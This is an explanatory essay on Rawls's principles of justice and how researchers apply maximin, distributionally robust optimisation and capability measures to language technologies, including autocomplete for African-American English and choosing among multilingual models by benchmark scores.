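# Rawls's theory of justice and the benefits and harms of language technologies

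## Rawls's principles and the kinds of benefit and harm at stake

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles free and equal people would accept for the society they live in. He called his answer justice as fairness and kept revising it for the next thirty years. Its best-known principle allows some people to have more than others only where the arrangement does as much as possible for those who have least.

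Computer scientists have since used that rule to judge software. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, repeats a description of Rawls as "artificial intelligence's favorite philosopher". Language technology is software that processes or produces human language, such as autocomplete, speech recognition, translation and chatbots. Its benefits do not reach all users evenly, as Su Lin Blodgett (2021) pointed out in *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing*, and it can harm some people, for instance by keeping speakers of non-standard dialects out of public discussion. Rawls offers a way to ask which of these inequalities are acceptable. But he was writing about constitutions, tax law and schools, and how much of his theory applies to software depends on details that the one-line version leaves out.

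### The two principles

Rawls reworded his principles several times, and the 2001 wording is his last. Gilabert (2015) prints the 1971, 1993 and 2001 versions together in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*.

Rawls's first principle gives everyone "the same indefeasible claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", provided the scheme is compatible with the same liberties for everyone else. An indefeasible claim is one that nobody can cancel or trade away. The second principle allows social and economic inequalities only under two conditions. They must be attached to "offices and positions open to all under conditions of ...", and they must work "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". The second condition is called the difference principle.

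Rawls lists the basic liberties, which include the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience, freedom from assault and psychological oppression, the right to hold personal property, and protection from arbitrary arrest. He does not include private ownership of the means of production.

Fair equality of opportunity requires more than a ban on discrimination. People with equal talent and equal willingness to use it should have equal prospects, whatever class they were born into. Gilabert imagines Sarah and Maria, who start with the same talent and drive. If Sarah ends up better qualified because her parents could pay for an excellent private school, the result is unjust even if no employer has discriminated against Maria.

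The difference principle is easiest to see in numbers. A worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* compares four imaginary economies by the average lifetime income of three groups:

| Group | Economy A | Economy B | Economy C | Economy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least advantaged | 10,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Most advantaged | 10,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |

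The difference principle selects C. Perfect equality (A) leaves the poorest group with a third of what it would have under C. If the groups are the same size, D has the highest average income, more than double that of C, but moving from C to D would cost the poorest group 10,000 so that everyone else could gain.

Rawls put these requirements in strict order: basic liberties, then fair equality of opportunity, then the difference principle. A society may not trade away a basic liberty for economic growth, even growth that helps the poor. For example, Rawls rejected a military draft that exempts college students on the grounds that educated civilians make the economy more productive. Conscription severely restricts basic liberty, so it must fall on everyone equally, even at an economic cost. People who apply the difference principle alone can easily overlook this order, and several harms of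 language technologies fall under the requirements that come before it.

### Where the principles come from and what they govern

Rawls argued for the principles with a thought experiment called the original position. Each citizen has a representative, and the representatives have only one chance to agree on principles for their society. They bargain behind a veil of ignorance, which means they don't know their citizen's race, sex, age, class, talents or religion, or how rich the society is. They do know general facts: that resources are moderately scarce, that people disagree about how to live, and whatever economics and psychology have settled. Rawls thought the agreement would be fair to all because representatives who don't know whom they represent can't choose principles that favour their own citizen.

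A representative who does not know what the citizen wants from life can still bargain for what Rawls called primary goods, the things a citizen needs under almost any plan of life. He listed the basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The social bases of self-respect are the public facts that support it, such as institutions that visibly give every citizen the same rights, and not the feeling itself. According to Gilabert, the liberty principle governs rights and choice of occupation, fair equality of opportunity governs offices, and the difference principle governs income and wealth. The social bases of self-respect depend on all of these principles together.

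The principles apply to what Rawls called the basic structure, which is a society's main institutions taken as one system, including the constitution, the courts, the economy and the family. He singled these out because they shape people's prospects, and even their ambitions, from the start of life, and because hardly anyone can opt out. People don't choose to enter them either, since they are born, as he put it in *A Theory of Justice*, into "some particular position in some particular society". Westerstrand (2024) notes in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* that scholars disagree about whether a private company, let alone its product, can be part of the basic structure.

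Rawls's theory is also restricted in its application because it is mostly ideal theory. He assumed that people generally comply with the principles and that conditions are good enough for them to do so, with no famine or state collapse. He thought non-ideal theory, which deals with crime, poverty and inherited injustice, should come afterwards and be guided by ideal theory. Lundgard warns that a principle meant for one set of social conditions can have unintended effects under another. That concern applies here because Rawls framed the difference principle for a society that already secures equal liberties and fair opportunity, while companies sell speech recognition in societies that secure neither to that standard. Rawls expressly left open how far the principle holds in such societies.

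### Maximin, leximin and the difference principle

Technical work often turns the difference principle into a rule called maximin. The philosopher Jacob Barrett defines maximin as a principle of justice in one sentence: an outcome is more just than another if its worst-off person is better off than the other outcome's worst-off person. Write uᵢ(a) for how well person i fares under option a. Maximin then means:

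choose the option a with the largest value of min( u₁(a), u₂(a), …, uₙ(a) )

The rule is silent when two options have equally badly off people at the bottom. Leximin breaks the tie by looking at the second worst-off, then the third, and so on up. Line people up from worst off to best off under each option, so that u₍₁₎(a) is the lowest value under a, u₍₂₎(a) the next lowest, and so on. Leximin means:

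a beats b if, for some k, u₍ₖ₎(a) > u₍ₖ₎(b), while u₍ⱼ₎(a) = u₍ⱼ₎(b) for every j < k

Suppose a firm can release one of three speech recognisers, and their accuracy for three groups of users is 70, 80 and 99 per cent for X, 70, 85 and 90 for Y, and 72, 72 and 72 for Z. Maximin picks Z. If Z is unavailable, X and Y tie under maximin, and leximin picks Y because 85 is higher than 80, although X has the higher average. The choice of Z over X shows why many people find maximin hard to accept, since a two-point gain for the worst-served group outweighs a 27-point loss for the best-served.

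Maximin and the difference principle differ in ways that matter for software, though it is understandable that people treat them as the same. Both pick C in the table of four economies, and Rawls did write down a leximin-like version of his principle. Shenoy and Martin recount that this version, the "lexical difference principle", works up from the worst-off social position to the best-off.

The difference principle ranks whole economic systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, it requires the system under which the least advantaged class would do better than under any other feasible one, once liberties and fair opportunity are secure. It compares life prospects, meaning what members of that class can expect over a complete life. Rawls wanted legislators to apply the principle when they write laws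 on property and taxation, rather than judges or officials to apply it case by case. He was not asking how to divide a fixed stock of goods among a given group of people. A single transcript or chatbot answer is very different from the economic systems he was ranking.

The least advantaged are also a different kind of group from the ones engineers usually have in mind. Rawls first suggested defining them as unskilled workers, or as people with less than half the median income. He was explicit that nobody belongs to the group by virtue of race, sex or nationality. The least advantaged are whoever has the smallest share under a given system, and they might be different people under another system. Speakers of a particular dialect, by contrast, are a group that exists before anyone builds the software. Many of them may be among the least advantaged, and this is likely in a society with a history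 of racial discrimination, but it needs to be established with evidence.

Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefit of a whole group, which includes more people than those at the very bottom. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that most readers take the difference principle to be leximin and that Rawls did not intend this. Because the principle applies to a group, it is somewhat less extreme than maximin over individuals. A small gain for one person at the bottom need not outweigh a large loss to others nearly as badly off.

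Maximin is the name of both a rule of equity and a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, already called these "two very different things". Confusing them is probably the most common misunderstanding of his argument for the difference principle. In a popular summary, people behind the veil of ignorance fear ending up at the bottom, play safe, and therefore choose the difference principle. Rawls later put part of the blame for the confusion on his own exposition.

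Rawls used cautious reasoning to defend the basic liberties against average utility, the principle that society should make average well-being as high as possible, but not to defend the difference principle. A representative whose citizen might belong to a persecuted minority would not risk choosing average utility. The difference principle has a stronger rival, which Rawls called restricted utility. It keeps the liberties and fair opportunity, guarantees everyone a decent minimum income, and then maximises average well-being. Cautious reasoning makes sense only when a single option has a tolerable worst result. Both the difference principle and restricted utility do, so cautious reasoning does not favour either.

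Rawls's argument for the difference principle over restricted utility was about reciprocity. Under the difference principle, the better-off gain only on terms that also help the worst-off. He expected that people living on the minimum under restricted utility, who may watch others gain at their expense, would become resentful and withdraw from public life. This is partly a prediction about psychology, and Rawls admitted that such mixed principles are much harder to argue against than plain utility. An engineer who defends a worst-group rule by saying that anyone behind the veil would play safe is therefore using an argument that Rawls did not use for the difference principle, and would need to defend it separately, though it might still be a good argument.

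### Measure and rule

Lundgard divides any principle of distribution into a measure, which is what people share out, and a rule, which is how they share it. "Equal predictive accuracy", a common standard in machine learning, has accuracy as its measure and equality as its rule. Rawls's measure is primary goods. His rule is the difference principle for income and wealth, and plain equality for basic liberties.

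Separating the rule from the measure is useful because critics of Rawls tend to object to only one of them. Amartya Sen and other capability theorists object to the measure, since the same resources do not give everyone the same real opportunities. The economist John Harsanyi objected to the rule, specifically Rawls's reliance on maximin. A project can also use the right rule with the wrong measure. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) gives an example from lending in which approval rates are the wrong thing to equalise. A bank that wants to help a disadvantaged group might require its software to approve loans at the same rate for every group. That can leave the disadvantaged group poorer in the long run, because more of its members default on loans they cannot repay.

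Buijsman proposes choosing whichever statistical standard has the largest effect on the most vulnerable group. This is closer to Rawls than requiring equal approval rates, because it takes into account what happens to people after the software produces its output. But developers may lack the knowledge they need to apply it, since they can learn from a test set who was approved but not who went bankrupt two years later.

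### What language technologies distribute

A good dictation tool saves typing, a translation tool helps people read a website or talk with a doctor, and a chatbot can help with a job application. Researchers have written far more about the harms of language technologies than about such benefits. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, sort the harms by what happens to the people affected.

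A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for one group than for another, as when a voice assistant mishears Black users more often than white users. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource. For example, automated moderation that penalises posts in African-American English at a higher rate pushes the people who write them out of online discussion. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group, as when a chatbot routinely misgenders transgender people. Talat and Blodgett add experiential harm, the effect on a person's state of mind. They describe an experiment in which Black participants who used an error-prone voice assistant reported more self-consciousness and lower self-esteem than white participants did.

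These harms fall under different parts of Rawls's theory. If software that screens job applicants marks people down for their dialect, the complaint falls under fair equality of opportunity. That principle takes priority over the difference principle, so showing that the software raises incomes at the bottom cannot answer the complaint. Representational harm comes closest to the social bases of self-respect, but the fit is loose. Rawls had in mind how public institutions treat citizens, and a drop in self-esteem during an experiment is a feeling rather than a public fact about someone's standing. Quality of service is not itself a primary good. Accurate dictation, for example, counts to the extent that it affects a primary good, such as a person's opportunity to do a job that now requires speech input.

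A Rawlsian would want to know which harms research measures, and researchers have often been vague about this. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), read 146 papers about "bias" in systems that handle written text. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a reason, but only four offered a technique for measuring or reducing it. Stereotyping was the reason in 50 papers and the target of a technique in 58. Another 23 gave a vague reason or none. About one paper in six mixed immediate harms such as stereotyping with more distant ones in its motivation, usually suggesting that stereotypes inside a model would later distort résumé screening. Many of these papers never measured the later effect.

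The survey covers the field before mid-2020, and its categories were still settling. Blodgett and colleagues classed performance gaps as a representational harm, whereas Talat and Blodgett now put them in a separate category. Talat and Blodgett report that researchers still often leave "bias" under-defined, and that bias scores from a model's internal workings often fail to correlate with scores from the product people use.

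Technical papers that borrow from Rawls mostly replace "benefit" with predictive accuracy, or a similar measure such as a low error rate, and "the least advantaged" with the group that has the worst score. A computer can then apply the difference principle by choosing, from the available models, the one whose worst group score is highest. This is convenient because a developer can calculate a model's accuracy for a group in an afternoon but cannot calculate the group's life prospects. But the group with the worst score may not be the least advantaged. It might be well-paid professionals with an unusual accent, and people too poor to own a device that runs the software have no score.

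## Autocomplete for speakers of African-American English

African-American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It has its own regular grammar, which allows double negatives and sentences without a form of "to be". Autocomplete systems learn mainly from other kinds of English, so they tend to offer AAE writers less useful suggestions, and messaging apps often mark AAE words as misspelt.

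Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treated gaps of this kind as a problem of distributive justice. They regarded predictive accuracy as a resource to be distributed and applied the difference principle to it, so that training should minimize the error of the worst-served group. They also borrowed Rawls's claim that the principle is stable, because minorities living under it have reason to accept and sustain it. For app users, the closest equivalent to this acceptance is continuing to use the app, and much of the paper concerns what happens when a badly served group stops using it.

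### How a fair system can become unfair

Developers usually train a model to make its average loss as small as possible. The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. If group k makes up a share aₖ of the users and has an average loss of Rₖ, then training minimises

a₁R₁ + a₂R₂ + … + aₙRₙ

Small groups have little influence on this sum. Suppose one group makes up 90 per cent of users and another 10 per cent. An adjustment that cuts the small group's loss by a full point lowers the average by 0.1. An adjustment that cuts the large group's loss by only 0.2 lowers the average by 0.18. If the model has room for just one of them, training favours the adjustment that helps the large group.

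Users then respond to the result. Hashimoto and colleagues model their response in rounds:

users in group k next round = users in group k now × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here ν(Rₖ) is the retention rate, the fraction of users who stay when their group's loss is Rₖ, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. Retention falls as loss rises. After each round, the developer retrains the model on data from the remaining users. A group with a high loss therefore shrinks, its share of the training data shrinks too, and the next model may fit it even less well.

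This can happen to groups that start out equal. In the paper's simplest example, every member of one group is at −1 and every member of the other is at 1. The model must give everyone the same number, and a user's loss is the squared distance between that number and the user's own. When the groups are equally large, the answer with the lowest average loss is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If the retention rate is e^(−loss), about 37 per cent of each group stays from one round to the next.

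The even split lasts only if small accidental differences in size die away. To find out, the paper calculates how strongly the groups' losses react when their shares shift slightly, which here comes to 4. It compares this with the strongest reaction that the user numbers can absorb without becoming unstable:

2 × (1 − e⁻¹) / e⁻¹ ≈ 3.4

Because 4 is greater than 3.4, any difference grows. For example, with 1,000 newcomers per group, each group holds steady at about 1,582 users. If chance gives the group at 1 a lead of 100 users, the best answer moves from 0 to about 0.03. That group's loss drops to 0.94, the other group's rises to 1.06, and after one round of departures and arrivals the lead is about 110. The lead keeps growing, and the only other equilibria are answers that match one group exactly and ignore the other.

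The mathematics shows what follows if users leave because of bad predictions and the developer retrains on those who remain. It doesn't show that they do leave. Someone who dislikes a phone's suggestions can turn them off and keep the phone, and a developer who trains on a fixed collection of text breaks the loop altogether. The analogy with Rawls is also strained at this point, since hardly anyone can opt out of the basic structure, whereas in this model people harm their own group's prospects precisely by opting out. (Anders Søgaard later simulated widening gaps as well, in an argument about Danish speech recognition that has its own section.)

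### Protecting a group without knowing who belongs to it

Companies seldom have labels showing which group each user belongs to, and it is often unclear in advance which groups matter. This makes it hard for a developer to track each group's loss. Hashimoto and colleagues instead used distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst case among a set of imagined populations.

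Each real user has a weight of 1. In an imagined population, some of these users have more weight and others less, as if certain kinds of user had become more common. Its distance from the real population is the average of (weight − 1)² over the real users. The developer chooses a maximum distance, considers every population within it, and trains the model to minimize the highest loss on any of them.

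The radius depends on the smallest group that the developer wants to protect. If that group makes up a share a of the users, the paper sets the radius at

(1/a − 1)²

For a = 0.2, this is (5 − 1)² = 16. The developer can form an imagined population of this group alone by multiplying its members' weights by 5 and setting everyone else's to 0. No weight is then more than 4 away from 1, so the average squared difference can't exceed 16. This population therefore lies within the radius, and the group's loss can't be higher than the worst-case loss that training reduces. The same holds for every group with at least a fifth of the users.

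A radius of 16 is larger than this group needs. The group's exact distance is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 1² = 4, so the larger radius also protects against many populations that no real group resembles. For a group that makes up a tenth of the users, the formula gives a radius of 81.

Nobody has to search through all these populations one by one. The problem reduces to choosing a cut-off η and minimising the average over all users of

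( max(loss − η, 0) )²

DRO ignores losses below the cut-off and squares the excess above it. With a cut-off of 2, losses of 1, 3 and 5 count as 0, 1 and 9, so training concentrates on the users for whom the model does worst. Hashimoto and colleagues give an example with nine-tenths of users at −1 and one-tenth at 1, using distance as the loss. Ordinary training produces an estimate of −1, while DRO produces one close to 0, halfway between the groups. In a longer simulation with two groups and a changing population, ordinary training usually began to fail one group after about 300 rounds, while DRO kept its accuracy at 80 per cent.

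DRO is in one respect closer to Rawls than methods that use demographic labels, because he did not define the least advantaged by race or nationality, and DRO protects whoever has the highest losses. But those people may not form a group in any ordinary sense. If a well-served group contains some users with very high losses, training may focus on them and neglect a minority whose members are all poorly served. Someone who deliberately feeds strange data into the system can also be indistinguishable from a minority user. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore call their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the users it protects may not be the people whom society has historically mistreated.

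### What the autocomplete experiment measured

For their language test, Hashimoto and colleagues used 366,361 tweets from a collection that earlier researchers had divided between African-American and white writers by statistical estimate. They made five training sets, with between 10 and 90 per cent AAE tweets, and trained one ordinary and one DRO system on each. All ten systems were bigram models, which predict the next word from only the previous word and are far simpler than current autocomplete.

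The researchers then collected 1,000 responses from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker copied ten assigned tweets, either all AAE or all standard American English, by clicking on an on-screen keyboard that offered suggestions. The researchers counted workers as staying with the product if they answered yes, in a survey afterwards, to a question about using the suggestions for their own writing.

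Hashimoto and colleagues simulated longer-term use of the systems, because a live experiment would have cost too much. They estimated from the survey how satisfaction and retention change with the share of AAE in the training data, and fed the estimates into their formula for the rounds. In the simulation, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention for standard English fell slightly. The difference principle would recommend accepting this small loss for the better-served group in return for the larger gain for the worse-served one, if these numbers measure the right thing.

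The survey asked workers how happy they were with "this hit", the marketplace's word for a paid task, so their satisfaction scores could also reflect the pay or the clumsy keyboard. More seriously, it did not ask whether they spoke AAE. As Lundgard points out, people of unknown background did the job as if they were speakers. The "minority" in the results consists of workers who copied AAE tweets, so the experiment supports the narrower claim that DRO makes AAE text easier to type.

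In their comments, the workers seemed to value a correct guess at a slang word more than a correct guess at a common one. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged a slight mismatch between their training loss and what satisfies people.

### Later tests of robust training

Most later work on language uses a variant called group DRO, with mixed results. The developer labels the groups in advance, and training keeps shifting weight towards whichever group currently has the highest loss.

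*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) tested group DRO and three other methods on court cases from the Council of Europe, the United States, Switzerland and China. The models had to predict things like which human rights a state had violated. No method reliably beat ordinary training across the ten attributes studied, which included the applicant's gender and the language of the ruling. Group DRO raised the worst group's score for four attributes and lowered it for six, compared with ordinary training of the same kind of model.

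On Swiss cases, group DRO raised the lowest score from 65.0 to 69.9 out of 100 when the groups were languages. When the groups were areas of law, it narrowed the gaps between them but lowered the worst score from 56.9 to 52.6 and the average from 69.4 to 57.5. Under the difference principle, that change made things worse because the worst-served group also lost, though someone who cares only about gaps might call it progress.

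The same study suggests that small group size may not be the main reason models perform worse for some groups. Less represented groups had the worst scores for only four of the ten attributes. Among the Swiss areas of law, public law had the most training cases and the lowest score. Some groups' cases are harder to predict, and giving those cases more weight may not help.

Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, including Hashimoto, found a more specific problem with group DRO in speech recognition (*CTC-DRO*, 2025). They fine-tuned two existing models on sets of languages, in 14 settings. Group DRO increased the error for the worst-performing language in seven settings and the average error in all 14. This happened because the training loss tends to be higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the models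 transcribed best. During training, almost all the weight could go to a single language, leaving little for the others.

The modified method compares batches of roughly equal audio length and slows the growth of any weight that is already large. It reduced the worst language's error in every set. The largest reduction was 47.1 per cent, for Cantonese, where the character error rate fell from 97.2 to 51.4 per cent. Although this greatly improved the worst-off position, a Cantonese speaker would still get a transcript with about one error for every two characters.

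By 2026, researchers were applying the same mathematics to groups of things other than people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts mathematics problems into bins and raises the success rate on the worst bin from 33.92 to 39.6 per cent. *RobustDebias* (2026) groups sentences by the demographic terms they contain, so a sentence that mentions religion belongs to the religion group regardless of who wrote it. Robust training is clearly no longer tied to its Rawlsian motivation. A better score on the hardest mathematics problems may be worth having, but it is not a matter of distributive justice, because no one is made worse off by which bin a problem falls into.

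### Whether speakers want more accuracy

Lundgard's objection to the autocomplete study is that accuracy is the wrong thing to distribute, so better robust training would not answer it. The objection comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who complained in a 1979 lecture that measures like Rawls's are based on good things instead of "what these good things do to human beings". For example, a computer doesn't give a blind person access to the internet if the software doesn't work with a screen reader. Sen proposed looking at capabilities, a person's real opportunities to be or do something of value.

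The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson adds that some injustices, such as stigma and shunning, consist in how people treat each other, so handing out more resources is unlikely to cure them. On this view accuracy is only a means, and whether it improves anyone's life depends on the person and the setting. As of 2020 nobody had asked AAE speakers how they would feel about better predictions, but Lundgard describes two possibilities. They might welcome them, since present systems treat their words as mistakes. Or they might find it insulting for a company's software to imitate AAE, which they use partly to mark solidarity with each other and to resist the dominant norm.

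*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about when a language model should use African-American English (AAE), including in autocomplete for emails and text messages. Participants mostly wanted standard English in formal settings, including email. For text messages, they were more open to a system that detects how the user writes and adapts. Across the survey, many wanted to be able to switch between the two varieties themselves.

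Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge how three language models continued excerpts of real AAE text, a task close to autocomplete. On average, the participants did not find the results mocking or offensive. But they leaned slightly towards calling tweets continued by Meta's Llama 3 mocking, with a mean of 0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.79 for the human originals. So the insult that Lundgard feared is a real possibility, though it depends on the model and the kind of text.

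Evidence from chatbots is less favourable to AAE. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, had 498 AAE speakers answer hard questions about short videos with suggestions from an assistant that used either AAE or standard English. Participants relied more on the standard English assistant, trusted it more and preferred it, although the researchers had expected them to rely more on the one that shared their dialect. *Finding A Voice* (2025) found that chatbots using heavy AAE scored significantly lower than those using lighter AAE, especially on inoffensiveness, probably because the heavy versions overdid phonetic spellings.

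Neither result settles whether speakers want better autocomplete, because a chatbot that addresses someone in AAE is different from a keyboard that recognises the words they are already typing. Lundgard was right that a gain in accuracy need not be a gain for the speaker. The surveys also give little reason to leave AAE out, because people can only choose between two varieties if the software handles both. At present, they often don't get to choose. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, discourage replies in AAE to prompts written in AAE. Many speakers might prefer the standard reply, but the paper argues that developers should let them decide.

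The philosopher Nancy Fraser's distinction between redistribution and recognition helps explain why the two sides don't address each other's points. Redistribution concerns who gets what, and recognition concerns whether others treat a person as an equal. Fraser argues that a theory need not choose between them. Lundgard gives the example of a public building with ramps and sign-language interpreters. Providing them costs money and acknowledges disabled people as members of the public. A keyboard that accepts AAE words without underlining them could serve both aims in a small way, but one that offers a caricature of AAE might be more accurate on a test set and still fail to convey that AAE speakers are equals.

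### Rawls's reply and its limits

Rawls's defenders have a serious argument for measuring justice by resources. People need to be able to check whether their institutions are just, so they need a measure that anyone can understand and verify. What someone earns and which rights the law gives them are fairly easy to find out. To find out what each person is able to do, an institution would have to collect a great deal of information, some of it private, and might still have no clear way to compare people in very different circumstances. Lundgard calls this the conflict between publicity and sensitivity. Predictive accuracy does well on publicity because anyone with the test set can recalculate it, which probably explains much of its appeal to engineers.

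The objection to accuracy also does not automatically defeat Rawls, whose list of primary goods is much broader and includes the social bases of self-respect. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replies that Rawls makes little use of the broad list when identifying the least advantaged. The difference principle needs a clear ranking of who has less, and she argues that Rawls gets one by looking at income and wealth alone. Thomas Pogge, who defends Rawls, agrees that the principle requires a complete ranking. A Rawlsian can answer that liberties and fair opportunity take priority over the difference principle and already address many of the wrongs that concern capability theorists. But this answer requires applying the whole theory, and the autocomplete study used only one of its principles.

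Lundgard concedes that the study skipped the principles Rawls gives priority and replaced primary goods with accuracy, and that a more faithful version might do better. It is also doubtful that a theory of society's main institutions was ever meant for a messaging app. Lundgard therefore calls Rawls's theory "only misapplied" rather than flawed. That seems fair, since the autocomplete study shows that a maximin rule can redirect a model's errors but doesn't test whether Rawls was right about justice.

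### Measuring capabilities in practice

If capabilities are the better measure, someone has to measure them. Lundgard adapts a procedure from earlier work on capabilities:

1. The people whom a system affects choose the capabilities that matter.
2. They choose indicators for each one, such as ratings or written testimony.
3. Where it makes sense, the developer converts each indicator to a score from 0 to 1.
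4. The developer combines the scores, for example by averaging them.
5. The developer improves the system until everyone reaches a minimum level, and then raises the minimum.

For autocomplete, AAE speakers might choose having enjoyable conversations by text and being able to correct or customise the suggestions. User ratings could indicate whether they enjoy the conversations, and checking the settings menu would show whether they can correct or customise the suggestions. Raising a minimum that everyone must reach has much the same effect as maximin, so a developer could keep a Rawlsian rule and change only what it applies to.

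Capability theorists disagree about who should draw up the list of capabilities. Sen leaves it to democratic discussion in each case. Nussbaum proposes ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and lets people work out the details locally. Anderson asks what people need to function as equal citizens. A fixed list is easier to check in public, but an open one better reflects what matters to a particular group of users.

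Developers who choose the indicators on their own can easily choose badly. *Can Justice be a measurable value for AI?* (Marassi, Patwardhan and Gargiulo, 2023) proposes a capability-based rating scale for language models, with headings such as transparency and accessibility, but does not test it. One suggested indicator is how well a model can infer users' personal characteristics, such as gender, with better inference counting as less fair. Applied to dialect, that rule would penalise a keyboard for recognising that someone writes in AAE, although some of the people Sandoval and colleagues surveyed wanted this for their text messages.

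Users' stated preferences are also hard to interpret because people may come to value things less when they have long been denied them, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. Sandoval and colleagues note that Black Americans have good reason to avoid AAE outside private life, because employers and schools have discriminated against people for using it. When speakers say they prefer standard English in emails, they may be expressing a taste or protecting themselves from a penalty, and researchers can't tell which from a rating scale. Interviews might show the difference, but they cost more.

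Measurement is still possible. A survey of 104 people and an experiment with 498 already cover much of the first two steps for AAE. Researchers now need a trial in which AAE speakers write their own messages with AAE suggestions they can switch on or off, recording over several months who keeps the suggestions on and why. The trial would also provide the first direct evidence on whether poor predictions drive these users away.

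## Choosing one model for many languages

The autocomplete study was about how to train a system, but many people who build language technology only have to choose among models that others have trained. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, describe a researcher who tests two models in 15 languages. Model A does better in ten, model B does better in three, and they tie in two. It isn't obvious which model is better. Choudhury and Deshpande found that researchers usually chose by comparing averages and, as far as they could tell, never explained why.

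These multilingual models first learn from unlabelled text in about a hundred languages. Developers then train them on labelled examples for a particular task, usually in English alone, because few other languages have enough labelled data. The models' main attraction is that they can then do the task in the other languages too, with varying success, though this often comes with a small loss of accuracy in high-resource languages. Choudhury and Deshpande argue that if people build such models to help low-resource languages, they should also consider fairness to languages when choosing a model.

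### What each rule picks

Their main example comes from *XTREME* (2020), a benchmark of nine tests that covers 40 languages. Two of the models it compares are XLM-R, which was trained on web text, and MMTE, which is part of a translation system. In one of the tests, TyDiQA, a model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much each model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

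| Language | XLM-R | MMTE |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 67.6 | 63.1 |
| Bengali | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| English | 71.5 | 62.9 |
| Finnish | 70.5 | 53.9 |
| Indonesian | 77.4 | 60.9 |
| Korean | 31.9 | 49.9 |
| Russian | 67.0 | 58.9 |
| Swahili | 66.1 | 63.1 |
| Telugu | 70.1 | 54.2 |
| Average | 65.1 | 58.1 |

The least controversial rule is Pareto dominance. One model dominates another if it does at least as well in every language and better in at least one. Nobody loses when a developer picks the dominant model, so nearly every theory of fairness recommends it. XLM-R dominates its rivals on five of the nine XTREME tests. On TyDiQA, XLM-R would dominate MMTE except that it does worse in Korean, so the rule cannot rank the two.

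XLM-R's average score is seven points higher than MMTE's, but its Korean score is 18 points lower. Choudhury and Deshpande describe choosing the model with the highest average as utilitarian, since gains in some languages can make up for a loss in another. Averaging also involves a choice of weights. A plain average gives every language the same weight, and they found no study that used any other weighting.

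Another option is to choose the model whose accuracy is most equal across languages. *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations* (2021) defines parity as the same accuracy in every language. Neither model comes near parity, but MMTE is closer, with a gap of 13.2 points between its best and worst languages, compared with 45.5 for XLM-R. However, a model that scored 30 in all nine languages would rank above both by this standard. Choudhury and Deshpande regard equal accuracy as a good long-term goal but a poor way to choose between existing models.

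Maximin ranks models only by their score in the worst-served language. It ranks MMTE, whose lowest score is 49.9, above XLM-R, whose lowest is 31.9. Choosing MMTE over XLM-R raises the Korean score by 18 points but lowers the scores of the other eight languages by about ten points on average, with Finnish losing the most. Maximin also ranks MMTE above a third model, mBERT, which has an average score of 59.7, because mBERT's lowest score is 49.3, 0.6 points below MMTE's.

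The choice of MMTE is much easier to defend on part-of-speech tagging, where the model labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. XLM-R averages 72.6 with a floor of 15.9, and MMTE averages 72.3 with a floor of 43.1. Here maximin gives up 0.3 points of average accuracy and raises the floor by 27.2. (A later version of XTREME gives slightly higher averages with the same difference between them.)

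The two rules select the same model more often than these examples suggest. The average selects XLM-R on all nine XTREME tests, and maximin selects it on six. On nine tests from a second benchmark, *XGLUE* (2020), the rules select different models only twice.

A company that can afford to run both models can avoid the dilemma by sending Korean questions to MMTE and all others to XLM-R. On TyDiQA, the lowest score for any language would then be 49.9 and the average would be 67.1. A customer who has to choose a single supplier for all languages still faces the dilemma.

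### Swahili as the training language

XGLUE also tested training on labelled examples in languages other than English. The task, in 15 languages, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The benchmark's creators concluded from the average scores that Spanish, Greek and Turkish were the best training languages. Choudhury and Deshpande applied maximin to the same results and found that Swahili was the best choice. This surprised them because Swahili had the lowest scores with most of the other training languages.

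| Training language | Average | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| English | 75.3 | 66.3 |
| Spanish | 76.4 | 67.7 |
| Greek | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Turkish | 76.4 | 69.3 |
| Swahili | 75.6 | 69.5 |

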